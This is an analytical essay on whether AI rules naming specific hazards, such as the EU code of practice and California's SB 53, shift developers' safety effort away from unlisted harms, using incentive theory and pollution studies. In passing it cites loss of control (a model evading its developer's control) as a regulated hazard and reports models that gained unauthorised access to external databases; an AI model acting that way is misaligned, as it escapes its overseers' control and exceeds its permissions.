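# Where AI developers direct safety effort when regulators name specific hazards

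## What the rules name, and what would show neglect

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put money, staff time and computing power into reducing the harms their models could cause. For years they mostly decided for themselves which harms to work on. Since 2025, two sets of rules have narrowed that choice for the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, with a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with it, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Both name a few severe hazards, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and people losing control of a model.

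The same models can do damage in other ways, for instance to users' mental health. One worry is that developers will work on the hazards in these short lists and neglect the rest. The worry is hard to test, partly because it combines several claims and partly because the lists are less tidy than most summaries suggest.

### The European list and the duty to look further

The AI Act uses a broad term, "systemic risk". It covers risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The short list comes from the code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four "specified systemic risks":

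- CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon easier for a malicious person to build.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by aiming persuasion or deception at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

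The manipulation item covers less than its name suggests. It fits an election campaign run on fabricated messages much better than a chatbot that draws one lonely user into dependence, although a developer could read "large populations" broadly enough to include a product with millions of such users.

Measure 2.1 of the code also places what can be called a residual duty on signatories, who must look for and manage serious hazards beyond those four. The developer first lists the risks that its model might pose, starting from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole) and drawing on examples that include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The developer must also take account of incidents,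 near misses and information from the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate and decides which ones are systemic risks of this particular model. The four specified risks are included whatever the developer concludes.

Much depends on which risks a developer selects. Samwald and colleagues give three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. If an old, weak image model can already produce fake nude pictures, a developer could argue that the harm is not specific to advanced capabilities and, after due consideration, properly drop it. The AI Office might or might not accept that argument.

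Once a developer selects another risk, it must treat that risk almost the same way as the four specified risks. It has to write scenarios for the risk, run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can or tends to do), estimate the risk's probability and severity, and monitor it after release. However, only the specified risks always require measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, the developer may use different acceptance criteria if tiers do not suit. The code also calls for forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier, and these do not apply to a risk without tiers.

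CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the code as four risks that developers always assess and others that they are expected to find. So does METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The four risks are "always selected", and the developer picks additional ones by asking whether they stem from advanced capabilities and could do damage at scale. In a drafting note, METR tells developers to write tiers for every selected risk, "not just the four key risks". METR adds that the template is not what it would recommend if no regulation required one.

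The Commission's August 2026 summary, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), adds "threats to fundamental rights" to the four specified risks in its list of large-scale harms that developers must address. In the code, fundamental rights are one of the five broad types of risk but are not on the specified list. The difference may be loose drafting or a hint about enforcement. Either way, the European duty covers more than the four specified risks.

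### California's definition

SB 53 has no counterpart to that search. Its duties apply to "catastrophic risk", which California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, had set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

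Meeting the numerical threshold is only half of SB 53's test. The official wording, given in the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also requires that the harm arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* mentions murder as one such crime); or evades the control of its developer or user. A disaster that happens in any other way is outside the definition, however large. Some summaries, including Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, print the death toll and the kinds of conduct as parallel items, which reads as though any one of them would be enough, including 51 deaths caused by a model in some other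 way.

The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a product injured a thousand users one at a time over a year, no single incident would reach the threshold. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists three more exclusions: information that is already publicly accessible, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

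| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including by helping human attackers | Attacks the model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Other serious crime by the model | Not specified | Listed, if without meaningful human oversight |
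| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified | Absent |
| Numerical threshold | None | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Hazards off the list | Developer must search for them and select by a stated process | No such duty |

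The European and Californian rules do differ on manipulation, as people usually mention, but the difference in the cyber row may matter as much in practice. The European item clearly covers a criminal who uses a model as an assistant and steers it at each step, but the Californian one seems not to.

### Who is bound, and since when

Unlike the Act, the code is voluntary. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk list. The large Chinese developers and Meta are not among the signatories. Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

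A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance by other means. The Commission promised stricter checks on companies that did not sign, according to UGGC Avocats. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the text in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* states that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

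The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, takes as a sign of active enforcement. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that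 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 could affect the law. The order seeks to limit the enforcement of state AI laws and, as Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* notes, directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge some of them in court. Still, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a law that California is implementing in November 2026.

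New York has followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026). Illinois has its own framework, which Ziosi also traces to SB 53.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has no such list. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The first, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, is that nobody has defined unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee wants ministers to set the limits through a new bill. On 1 December the government was still at an earlier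 stage. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes four broad international guardrails, the first being that AI does what people want, and asks companies to cooperate.

Britain does have laws that apply to AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, complains that they are a patchwork. They address particular harms and sectors, mostly apply when someone deploys an AI system, and leave gaps, according to the Committee. Narrower laws elsewhere also name further hazards. Some American states regulate companion chatbots, and since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

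A hazard can therefore be on one list and off another, or join a list late. Here, a *named hazard* is a kind of harm that a law, or an official code under it, lists as one the developer must assess or control. An *unnamed hazard* is one that the developer's product could cause but that no applicable rule lists in that way. Public mental health is a borderline case because the code mentions it, but only as an example to consider and perhaps discard. It counts here as unnamed, though a residual duty still applies to it.

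### Three different claims

"Developers neglect whatever the rules leave out" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is *concentration*, meaning that more safety effort goes to named hazards than to unnamed ones, whatever the reason. *Safety effort* here includes money, staff time, computing power, evaluations, research and safeguards. Detailed enough records would show whether concentration exists. It is not necessarily a fault. If engineered pandemics are the worst thing a model could cause, a sensible developer would concentrate on them even without a law.

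*Displacement* means that naming some hazards causes developers to put less effort into the others than they would have without the rule. *Spillover* is the opposite, where naming some hazards causes effort or safety on the others to be higher than it would have been. An example of spillover would be a developer that built a monitoring system to catch bioweapon queries, then also used it to watch for signs of suicidal distress because doing so took little extra work.

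Then there is the claim that most people care about, that the rule leaves the world with more harm overall.

A hypothetical example shows how concentration, displacement and spillover differ. Suppose a developer has 60 people working on named hazards and 40 on unnamed ones when a rule is introduced, and two years later it has 110 and 50. Effort is now more concentrated on named hazards, even though ten more people work on unnamed ones. Whether the rule displaced work on unnamed hazards depends on how many people would have been doing it without the rule, which the staffing figures don't show. If there would have been 70, the rule displaced 20. If there would have been 40, it produced a spillover of ten.

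Let U₁ be effort on unnamed hazards with the rule in force, and U₀ what that effort would have been at the same date without the rule. Displacement means U₁ < U₀, and spillover in effort means U₁ > U₀. Anyone with access to the company can in principle observe U₁. Nobody can observe U₀, because the rule was in force during those two years. It has to be estimated, and any claim about displacement is only as reliable as that estimate.

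Showing that the rule increased harm takes a further step. In the version where the rule displaced 20 people, the developer might have had 80 people on named hazards without it, instead of 110. The rule would then have left 20 fewer people on other hazards and 30 more on named ones. If each person prevents the same amount of harm in either group, the rule reduces total harm despite the displacement. If each person on named hazards prevents only half as much, the 30 added people prevent as much harm as 15 people on other hazards would, and total harm rises. Nobody has good figures for how much harm each person prevents when the hazard is a rare catastrophe, so the third claim rests on judgement even where the second is well supported.

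### Where a comparison might come from

A before-and-after comparison may not show how a law changed developers' safety priorities. Lawmakers may have partly copied those priorities, in which case a match between them and the law tells us little about what the law did. Anthropic has had a voluntary safety framework (a self-chosen policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does about them) since 2023. When it published its compliance framework for SB 53, it described much of the content as an evolution of what it had done for years, and praised the law for formalising practices that responsible labs already followed.

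The threats also changed over the same months. Ziosi notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Any developer would have put more people on cyber risk in 2026, even if regulators hadn't named it. There is also no clear baseline period, because the code came out in July 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and European enforcement began that August, with drafts circulating before each.

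Comparing countries does not help much either. A developer typically sells the same model in London, Paris and San Francisco, and most of the safety work applies wherever the model is sold. Britain has no list, but it also has no separate group of leading developers unaffected by the lists elsewhere.

Comparing companies is somewhat better, because Meta refused to sign the code and smaller developers fall below SB 53's thresholds. But Meta is still subject to the Act. Its reasons for refusing may also shape how it runs its safety work, and small developers differ from large ones in nearly every way.

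The remaining option is to compare hazards. The European list includes manipulation, but the Californian one does not. Sexual images moved from the code's list of examples to an outright ban. If effort on such a hazard jumps soon after a rule names it, while effort on similar hazards keeps to its earlier trend, the rule probably contributed to the jump. This is decent evidence that naming a hazard raises effort on it, but much poorer evidence about displacement, because the unnamed hazards are the baseline and displacement would lower it. Moving ten people from unnamed to named hazards widens the gap between the two by 20, and so does hiring 20 new people for the named hazards without taking anyone from other work. Telling these cases apart requires data on effort on unnamed hazards over time and a defensible estimate of where it was heading before the rule.

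### What could count as effort

All of this assumes that someone can measure safety effort. There are several possible measures, and each has a different flaw.

- Money is the most direct measure, but no public source appears to break a developer's safety spending down by hazard. Even inside a company the split would be partly arbitrary, since one filter on users' requests can serve five hazards.
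- Staff numbers have the same problem of shared work. Team names also change more often than the work does, and contractors and outside testers may not show up at all.
- Computing power is countable in principle. But hazards differ in how much of it they need, and a study of how users fare over months of conversation may need patience and psychologists far more than processors.
- Evaluations are easy to count from published documents. A quick question-and-answer test and a long trial with human participants are both acceptable methods under the code, and in a tally each scores one.
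- Research papers show what a company chose to publish. Work on biological weapons is exactly the kind that researchers have reason to hold back, so paper counts may understate effort on named hazards.
- Safeguards in the finished product are visible from outside, though a cheap one can prevent a lot of harm and an expensive one very little.
- Space in risk documents is the easiest thing to measure and perhaps the most misleading. A lawyer who drafts a document to satisfy SB 53 will follow SB 53's list whatever the engineers down the corridor are doing.
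- Incident counts record harm and not effort, and duties to report incidents bring in more of whatever the regulator asked about.

Better records may exist out of public view. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires adequate staffing and computing budgets for the teams that run evaluations, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report describing the resources it gave those teams. The report does not give a budget for each hazard, but because evaluations are done risk by risk, an official could learn a fair amount about where the effort went by comparing several years of reports. The public sees only summaries, published "as necessary".

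## What incentive theory predicts when only some hazards are regulated

Outsiders cannot see how a developer divides its safety effort, but they can work out how a developer that responds to incentives would divide it. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied a similar problem, in which an employee has several tasks and the employer can check only some of them. Their models imply that naming one hazard can reduce effort on the others, leave it unchanged or increase it. The effect depends mostly on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people, machines and time.

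### Work that an employer can and cannot measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each and bears a cost that depends on the whole combination. The principal sees noisy signals of performance rather than effort itself, perhaps on only some of the tasks, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those signals. The agent adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns.

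A larger bonus for a single task makes an agent work harder but also exposes the agent to more risk. If the agent has several tasks, the bonus also affects how they divide their effort among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

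Either side could be right, depending on how time spent on basic skills affects the teaching of higher skills. If it makes higher skills harder to teach, the two tasks are substitutes, and paying for test scores pulls effort away from higher skills. If it makes them easier to teach, the tasks are complements, so the bonus increases effort on both and the case for it is stronger.

When tasks are substitutes, the best bonus may be small or zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor doesn't care which task an hour goes to, the job is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured tasks, and the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time then shifts all the contractor's effort to speed,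 and the homeowner gets nothing of value. A fixed wage does better, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

These are strong assumptions, especially that hours are interchangeable. But a milder version holds more widely in their model: the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentive should be on any task that competes with it.

The principal can also reassign tasks instead of weakening the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, so that neither can neglect the unmeasured tasks in favour of the measured ones.

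When this model is applied to AI, the regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent and the named hazards are the measured tasks. The fit is imperfect because a regulator pays no wage and a developer, unlike a teacher, can hire more people. But the main question is still whether work on one hazard makes work on another harder or easier.

### A developer with two hazards

A small example makes the answer exact. A developer chooses effort t₁ on a named hazard and t₂ on an unnamed one. Its cost is

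½(t₁² + t₂² + 2g·t₁·t₂),

where g, a number between −1 and 1, says how the two kinds of work interact. If g is positive, effort on one hazard makes effort on the other more expensive. If g is negative, it makes it cheaper.

Even without a rule, the developer gains 1 from each unit of effort on either hazard, because it wants to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. Regulation adds r for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. The developer raises each kind of effort until the last unit just pays for itself, so

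1 + r = t₁ + g·t₂ and 1 = t₂ + g·t₁.

Solving the two equations gives

t₁ = (1 + r − g)/(1 − g²) and t₂ = (1 − g(1 + r))/(1 − g²),

as long as neither comes out negative. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 then has these effects:

| | Named hazard (t₁) | Unnamed hazard (t₂) | Named hazard's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 (the work competes) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 | 50% → 80% |
| g = 0 (the work is independent) | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 | 50% → 60% |
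| g = −0.5 (the work helps) | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 | 50% → 53% |

Effort becomes more concentrated on the named hazard in every row, including the one where effort on the unnamed hazard also rises, so we cannot distinguish displacement from spillover by concentration alone.

The second equation can be rewritten as t₂ = 1 − g·t₁, where t₁ is effort on the named hazard and t₂ is effort on the unnamed one. When a rule raises t₁ by one unit, t₂ falls by g units. If g is 0.5, adding two people to work on the named hazard takes one person off the unnamed one.

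Displacement does not necessarily increase total harm. With g = 0.5, the rule adds 0.67 units of effort on the named hazard and removes 0.33 from the unnamed one. Leaving the cost of effort aside, harm increases only if a unit of effort on the unnamed hazard prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit on the named one. In general, this threshold is 1/g, so it rises to 10 when the two kinds of work barely compete (say, g = 0.1) and falls to about 1.1 at g = 0.9.

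The ratio could easily be above or below two, and it will differ from one unnamed hazard to the next. It depends on how much harm the next unit of effort would prevent, which may have little to do with the size of the hazard. Regulators presumably named engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks because the worst cases are so bad, which suggests that effort there is worth a lot. But a developer that has worked for years to reduce the risk from biological weapons may have already made the easy improvements, while some may remain for a hazard that few people have studied.

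The same threshold appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best incentive. Let h₁ and h₂ be the harm that a unit of effort on each hazard prevents for everyone else. If the regulator measures t₁ without error and cannot measure t₂ at all, the best reward in this example, counting effort costs, is r = h₁ − g·h₂. The reward shrinks as competition between the tasks grows, and it falls below zero once h₂ exceeds h₁/g. The regulator would then do better to discourage work on the named hazard, an odd result that suggests it should find a way to reward work on the other one.

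The European residual duty is an attempt at that. Suppose the duty adds s to the developer's gain from each unit of t₂. Effort on the unnamed hazard then stays where it was if s = g·r. With g = 0.5 and r = 0.5, an incentive of 0.25 is enough, so the residual duty can be half as strong as the named one and still cancel the displacement. SB 53 adds no such incentive, so s = 0. To apply the European duty, the AI Office has to judge whether a developer searched honestly for unlisted hazards, which is much harder than checking whether it ran a bioweapons evaluation.

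Real rules also tend to require a minimum instead of paying by the unit, and a minimum changes effort only when it exceeds what the developer would choose anyway. With g = 0.5, the developer already chooses 0.67 units on the named hazard, so a law that requires 0.6 changes nothing. A law that requires 1 unit reduces effort on the unnamed hazard from 0.67 to 0.5. If Anthropic's SB 53 framework mostly continued its earlier practice, as the company said, the law's minimum was near or below the company's existing effort and would have displaced little effort on unnamed hazards.

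### What makes hazards compete inside a laboratory

In a real company, g differs between pairs of hazards and depends on where the extra resources for a named hazard come from.

Projects on named and unnamed hazards compete for generalists: engineers who build evaluations, researchers who train the filters that block dangerous requests, and the few managers who decide what counts as safe enough. They compete for scarce specialists only if the same specialists would otherwise have worked on the unnamed hazard. A virologist whom a developer moves to bioweapons testing, for example, would not otherwise have studied how a chatbot affects teenagers with eating disorders.

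Testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack can take many lengthy runs. If a rule requires these tests and the computing power comes out of a fixed safety budget, less is left for work on other hazards. Taking it from the team training the next model would leave less for developing the product, but would not reduce the amount available for other hazards.

Launch deadlines are probably the hardest constraint, because spending more can save only so much time. A developer has a limited number of days between finishing a model and releasing it. When a legally required test and a voluntary one need the same staff in the last week, the voluntary one will tend to be delayed.

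Users' patience is another, less visible limit. Every filter blocks some harmless requests, and a company that already accepts some wrongful refusals for the sake of biosecurity may be reluctant to accept more for another purpose.

Other parts of safety work make g negative. A monitoring system built to catch requests about weapons needs a way to scan conversations, staff to review the alerts and a procedure for suspending accounts. Once a developer has these, adding a category for another harm costs a fraction of what the first one did. An incident-response team that can withdraw a faulty model overnight is useful whatever the fault. Security helps even more broadly, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards against every hazard.

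The balance between displacement and spillover probably shifts with time. In the months after a new duty begins, staff and processors are more or less fixed, so work on regulated hazards competes with work on other hazards. Two years later, the company has hired more people and built tools that both kinds of work can use. The same rule could therefore reduce effort on unregulated hazards at first and increase it later.

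Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about dividing jobs suggests that a developer could make g smaller by creating a separate team for unnamed hazards, with its own budget and reserved time before each launch. This would help much less if the team had to borrow its engineers from the group that answers to the regulator.

### Harms that reach developers through the courts

In the example, the developer gained 1 from each unit of safety effort before any rule existed. Part of that gain comes from liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured. A court can order compensation even for a harm that no legislator foresaw or listed.

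Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two methods and identifies four considerations that decide which is better for a given risk:

- whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each method costs to administer.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), formalizes the main considerations. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about the risk, and liability falls short because some injurers are never sued and others cannot pay in full. Either method can work better than the other, and using both is generally better than using one.

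For AI, these considerations suggest a division of labour between regulation and liability that roughly matches the short lists. No developer could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. A company with assets of $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage would bear at most 5% of the loss, so liability gives it far too little reason to take care. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. This is a strong argument for naming catastrophes in advance.

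The case is different when a chatbot contributes to one user's death. The company can afford the damages, the family knows whom to blame, and the developer knows far more than any official about how its product behaves with distressed users. The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore supply much of the incentive that the rule does not. In the example, it raises the gain from t₂ above 1.

Some hazards that regulators don't name are also hard to sue over. If a model makes a million people slightly more anxious or credulous, hardly any of them has enough at stake to sue, and none could easily prove what caused the change. Large-scale manipulation, which the Californian list omits, presents these problems, as does discrimination that shows up only in statistics. On Shavell's reasoning, neglect should be worst among hazards that are both off the list and hard to bring to court, which is a narrower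 prediction than neglect of everything off the list.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches the compatible conclusion that market forces reinforce liability fairly well for product accidents and small risks, but much less well for catastrophes. Trout lists several things that weaken leading AI developers' incentive to take care, including judgment-proofness (having too few assets to pay full damages), a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that is expensive up front and also benefits competitors.

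Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but did not fund the research, recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic rather than routine risks. Such a mandate would give developers a second incentive to reduce much the same hazards already named in the rules.

### Why developers invest without any rule

The rest of the gain comes from customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly in the basic version of the model.

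The provider still invests in safety because it collects part of the resulting savings through the fee it charges each business for access. It chooses how much safety training to do before it bargains over that fee. Each business then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the businesses compete for customers. A safer model saves a business money on accidents and extra training, so the business will pay more for access.

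The provider collects only part of the benefit from its investment, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The businesses would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but they negotiate fees separately, so this does not happen. Competition generally leads the businesses themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals.

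Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If lawmakers only shift part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, safety stays the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Additional liability encourages safety training by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages training by making the whole trade less profitable. Safety improves if training can remove most of the extra cost.

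This model covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. The new rules do not name most of the hazards that paying customers notice, but developers would have a commercial reason to work on those hazards even if regulators ignored them. A bioweapon hurts people who never bought anything from the developer or its customers, so the developer's fees do not reflect their losses.

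Commercial pressure doesn't address all the hazards that regulators leave unnamed. For example, a business will pay to avoid a chatbot that insults its clients, but it has less reason to pay for one that discourages them from coming back too often.

Tsoy's extension to several kinds of safety cannot show whether regulating some hazards displaces effort from others, because it assumes separate costs for each kind. The provider then solves each problem separately, which is equivalent to assuming that g is zero.

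### When a weak rule backfires

A rule can also reduce safety without shifting effort from one hazard to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes how this can happen with two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

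In the simplest version, the generalist and the specialist have equal costs and split the revenue in half. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product ends up at 0.5. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.4, the generalist can stop investing. The specialist will then supply the full 0.4, because it is required to and still makes a small profit. The generalist's profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.2, since it keeps half the revenue and has no costs. The product's safety falls from 0.5 without the rule to 0.4 with it.

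A weaker requirement of 0.3 would have no effect, because the generalist's half of the revenue would be only 0.15 and it would keep investing. In this version, requirements from about 0.375 to just under 0.5 lower safety. In the paper's own worked example, the companies also renegotiate their shares, and a requirement of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues prove, for the one-dimensional version of their model, that some requirement just below the unregulated level will backfire unless one company takes all the revenue. The effect disappears once the requirement is at or above the unregulated level, because a specialist that complies cannot deliver a less safe product than before. Regulating both companies can work better than regulating neither. For example, with a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1 and both companies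 earn more, because each can rely on the other to meet its minimum.

Tsoy's model also has a provider upstream and businesses downstream, but a minimum standard never lowers investment, whichever side it binds. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and its lack of a direct account of competition and bargaining. Timing also seems to matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before anyone invests, so the generalist can leave the work to the specialist without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's, they settle the fee after the provider has invested, and a business that faces a large bill for extra safety training will pay less for access. A long-term revenue-sharing deal looks more like Laufer and colleagues' model, while prices that a developer can revise at short notice look more like Tsoy's. Nobody has tested either model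 against data from AI companies.

This kind of backfiring is not much of a concern for the hazards on the short lists, because the European code and SB 53 both bind the developers of the general models. It matters more for laws that apply only to whoever deploys a system, as many of the British ones do. Laufer and colleagues also treat safety as a single quantity, so their result is about which company does the safety work, not whether work on bioweapons crowds out work on mental health.

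### Observations that would tell the cases apart

The most direct evidence would be a change in effort on unnamed hazards when a rule raises effort on named ones. Suppose a new duty leads a developer to assign 12 more people to named hazards, and its other safety teams end up with six fewer people than expected. That suggests g is about 0.5. If the other teams' staffing and output stay as expected, g is near zero. If those teams end up with more people than expected, or achieve more with the same number, g is negative. Economists have run similar tests on factories, cars and hospitals.

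Within a company, displacement should be largest for work that needs the same engineers in the same weeks before a launch, and close to zero for work with its own staff. If work on an unnamed hazard with a wholly separate team is cut as much as work that shares its engineers and time with the bioweapons group, competition for those resources is probably not the reason. A change of management or a shortage of money would explain the pattern better.

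Spillover should leave evidence that can be dated, such as a developer extending a tool from a named hazard to an unnamed one within months and with few extra staff. This counts as spillover only if the rule led to the extension. An extension made the week after a lawsuit may be a response to the lawsuit instead.

Some unnamed hazards harm people who could sue or business customers who would complain, while others spread their harm widely. If the first group keeps its share of safety effort while the second loses share, liability and the market are filling part of the gap that the rules leave. If both groups lose share similarly, courts and customers have less influence on safety effort than Shavell's and Tsoy's reasoning would suggest.

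If a developer already meets a regulatory minimum, the requirement should change little besides its documents. Researchers can test this by checking whether staff numbers, computing budgets or the depth of evaluations change when the compliance framework appears.

Backfiring would differ from all of these because it involves a single hazard and two companies, a developer and a business that deploys its model. After a law binds only the deploying business, the developer would do less work on the hazard the law addresses and the business would do more, but the product would end up less safe than before.

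## Pollution limits and car crash tests

Long records of how hazards fare when regulators leave them out exist for rivers, factories and cars, but not for AI development. Researchers have measured a hazard that an authority targeted and a similar one that it ignored, often in the same places and years. They can check whether the ignored hazard got worse, which would suggest displacement, or merely failed to improve, which can happen without it. Most of these studies measure pollution or damage rather than effort, so they show more clearly what happened to a hazard than who was working on it.

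### Chinese officials and the pollutant that counted

China's central government used to promote provincial leaders largely for economic growth. A factory at the downstream edge of a province added to that province's output, but its waste flowed into the next province, so leaders had little reason to clean it up. The five-year plan outlined in 2005 set binding targets for sulphur dioxide and for chemical oxygen demand (COD), a rough measure of organic waste in water. Leaders who missed the targets could lose their posts. In 2007 the government announced that the two targets would outweigh all of a leader's other achievements.

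Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, studied what this did to the rivers. Their working version, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), describes data from 499 monitoring stations between 2004 and 2010, 127 of them at provincial borders. The central government runs the stations, so local officials had little chance to alter the readings. For each year the researchers estimated

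(change since 2004 at border stations) − (change since 2004 at interior stations),

after allowing for lasting differences between stations and for local economic output. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the rivers equally, such as a national shift to cleaner machinery.

Before the reform, chemical oxygen demand (COD) at the borders averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70% more than in the interior, according to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015). After the reform, COD fell across the country, and by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than in the interior. The drop was larger where leaders were young enough to hope for promotion, which makes it more likely that the targets caused the drop.

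The working version also covers seven measures of water quality that had no target. They include petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which Kahn and colleagues consider more harmful to health than COD. None of these four fell significantly faster at the borders than in the interior.

That is weaker than it sounds, because some of the estimates are imprecise. Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, another measure of organic waste, should usually fall when COD does. By 2010 it had fallen by 0.5 milligrams more at the borders, but the margin of error was over 2 milligrams either way, wide enough to include a drop as large as the one published for COD.

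Dissolved oxygen rose faster at the borders in 2009 and 2010. More oxygen generally means cleaner water, but the working version counts the rise as extra pollution. The rise also isn't good evidence of spillover to a separate hazard, since water with less organic waste tends to keep more of its oxygen.

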